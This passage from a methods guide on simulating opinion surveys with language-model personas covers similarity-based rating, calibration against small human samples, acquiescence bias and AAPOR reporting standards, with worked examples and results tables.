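| Similarity to the reference statement | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| After subtracting 0.60 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Share of the answer | 0% | 7% | 20% | 40% | 33% |

The reply counts partly as a 4, partly as a 5 and so on, with an average of 4.0. Maier and colleagues used six sets of reference statements and averaged the results.

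The method was tested on 57 American product surveys with 9,300 participants. One measure was how closely the distribution of simulated answers matched that of human ratings, with 1 being a perfect match. The other was the correlation between the products' average simulated and human ratings, expressed as a percentage of the correlation between two random halves of the human sample.

| Method | Match with human distribution, GPT-4o | Match, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Correlation achieved, GPT-4o |
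|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating from 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 80% |
| Free text, then a rating by the same model | 0.72 | 0.59 | 85% |
| Free text, then similarity | 0.88 | 0.80 | 90% |

The distribution improves greatly, but this does not show that the simulated consumers differ from each other as people do. The method spreads each reply over several ratings, so even a thousand identical replies would produce a varied distribution.

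When Maier and colleagues removed the demographic details from Gemini's prompts, the match with the human distribution rose to 0.91, but the correlation with people's product ratings fell from 92% to 50% of the attainable level. For direct ratings, prompting models to use the upper end of the scale also improved the distribution and weakened the correlation. Adjusting a simulation until its distribution looks human may therefore make it less useful for predicting how people rate products.

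The reference statements are another weakness. Maier and colleagues adjusted them by hand for the same 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new questions. In a single trial with new statements and a question about a product's relevance, the match was 0.81 and the correlation was 82%. The surveys covered only personal care products. Some of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive and the others for PyMC Labs, a consultancy.

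It is also unclear whether the method reduces acquiescence. Maier and colleagues did not test opposite statements, and their human benchmark may be too positive, since people often overstate what they would buy. The simulated consumers rated unattractive products lower than people did, but determining which ratings were closer to the truth would require sales figures.

### Calibration on human answers

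Calibration compares some of the agents' answers with those of the real people they represent and uses the difference to correct the total. The methods so far try to correct the agents without asking any people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the general approach to calibration, in which the correction keeps the model's errors from biasing the estimate.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used the estimator

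estimate = λ × (average of all agents) + (average of the people − λ × average of their agents).

The first part comes from a large pool of agents whose real counterparts did not answer the question. "Their agents" are the ones built from the people who did answer. The weight λ runs from 0, where the agents have no effect, to 1, where they are used fully.

Suppose 62% of the large pool agree with a statement. Of 100 real people, 50 agree, while 60 of the agents built from them do. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 + (50 − 60), or 52%. With λ = 0.3, it is 18.6 + (50 − 18), or 50.6%. The software chooses the λ that should make the estimate most precise.

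Krsteski and colleagues applied this to three questions, about Americans' diet, their standard of living and the Supreme Court, with 100 human answers to each. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value. The last column shows how much larger a purely human sample would need to be for the same precision.

| How the researchers produced the simulated answers | Error before | Error after | Gain in human sample size |
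|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic personas | 56% | 4% | 4% |
| Personas based on past answers | 51% | 5% | 7% |
| Model trained on the survey's earlier rounds | 35% | 3% | 2% |
| Model trained on other opinion questions | 86% | 3% | 1% |

The large fall in error is due mostly to the human answers. The average λ was 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the estimates came mostly from the 100 people surveyed. The best result was on the diet question, where adding the simulated answers made the estimate about as precise as one from 114 people. When the researchers fixed λ at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 people alone.

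The small gains are what the formula predicts. With a very large pool of agents and the best λ,

gain in sample size = 1 / (1 − r²) − 1,

where r is the correlation between people's answers and those of their own agents. *Answering the persona, not the person* found a correlation of 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which would give a gain of 8.5%. To double the effective sample, the correlation would have to reach 0.71.

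An agent's answers can be useful even when they are inaccurate. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) shows that the precision of the result depends on how hard the model's errors are to correct. If every agent rates a statement exactly half a point higher than its human counterpart, answers from a few people are enough to correct all the ratings. Errors that vary unpredictably from person to person are much harder to remove. Calibration should therefore work well when all agents lean towards agreement by the same amount.

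Calibration moves the estimate towards the people's answers, including their acquiescence. If the 100 people saw only the original agree/disagree statement, the result predicts a human poll with that wording. A researcher who wants the underlying opinion should give half of the people the opposite statement, or ask an item-specific question instead.

A correction for the whole population can also make a subgroup's estimate worse. On the diet question, the error fell in six of the seven groups that Krsteski and colleagues report, but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% among women. Calibrating an average also leaves the individual answers uncorrected, so it does not make the data suitable for studying how opinions relate to one another.

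The human respondents used for comparison have to answer the same question as the agents. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) reports that simulated answers came within 2.1 points of a human poll on approval of Donald Trump but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Accuracy on a familiar question is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on a new one.

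If there are enough human answers, a researcher might also use some to train the model. With 1,000 answers to divide, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 for training and 800 for the correction. The two groups must not overlap, because the model fits the people it was trained on unusually well, which would make the correction too small.

### Running and reporting a simulated poll

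*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) is guidance from a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). It warns of particularly serious risks when researchers use synthetic responses for anything beyond clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. It also recommends checking whether a model does the intended task, does it well, gives stable results when the prompt or model changes, and gives consistent results across repeated runs.

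For a simulated agree/disagree poll, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Decide whether to estimate the agents' stance or predict a human poll, and write this down before seeing any answers.
2. Use an item-specific question if the result does not have to match an older agree/disagree poll. Otherwise, write the statement and its closest true opposite, and allow "no opinion" where that is a reasonable answer.
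3. Choose a fixed model version and restrict its output to the valid options. Test a few agents first, including a question with an obvious answer to catch errors in the code.
4. Put both statements to every agent in separate contexts, with the options in both orders. Add several paraphrases of each statement.
5. Calculate the balanced support and the lean for the whole sample and for each important subgroup. If the lean is large, treat the support figure as unreliable.
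6. For any claim about a real population, collect human answers to the same question and calibrate the result.

The report should give the percentages for each wording and order as well as the balanced figure, so readers can check the correction. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) recommends recording the model version, prompts, settings and validation procedure. The researcher should add the dates, the number of invalid answers and refusals, and how much reasoning the model actually did.

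If a second model classified the answers, its details belong in the report too. Under GUIDE-LLM, a checklist reproduced in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), researchers should complete separate entries for models that serve different purposes.

The name of the exercise matters as well. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) reserves "poll", "survey" and "respondent" for research with people. It requires researchers to identify AI-generated cases, describe how they produced them and state how many human responses they collected. "Simulated poll" is convenient shorthand among researchers, but a public report should use a different term. For the voting example, it might read:

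> These results come from AI-generated responses and do not measure public opinion. In response to one statement, 62% agreed that citizens have a duty to vote. In response to the opposite statement, 55% agreed that they have no such duty. Balancing the two gives 53.5% support for a duty to vote, with a lean of 8.5 points towards agreement.
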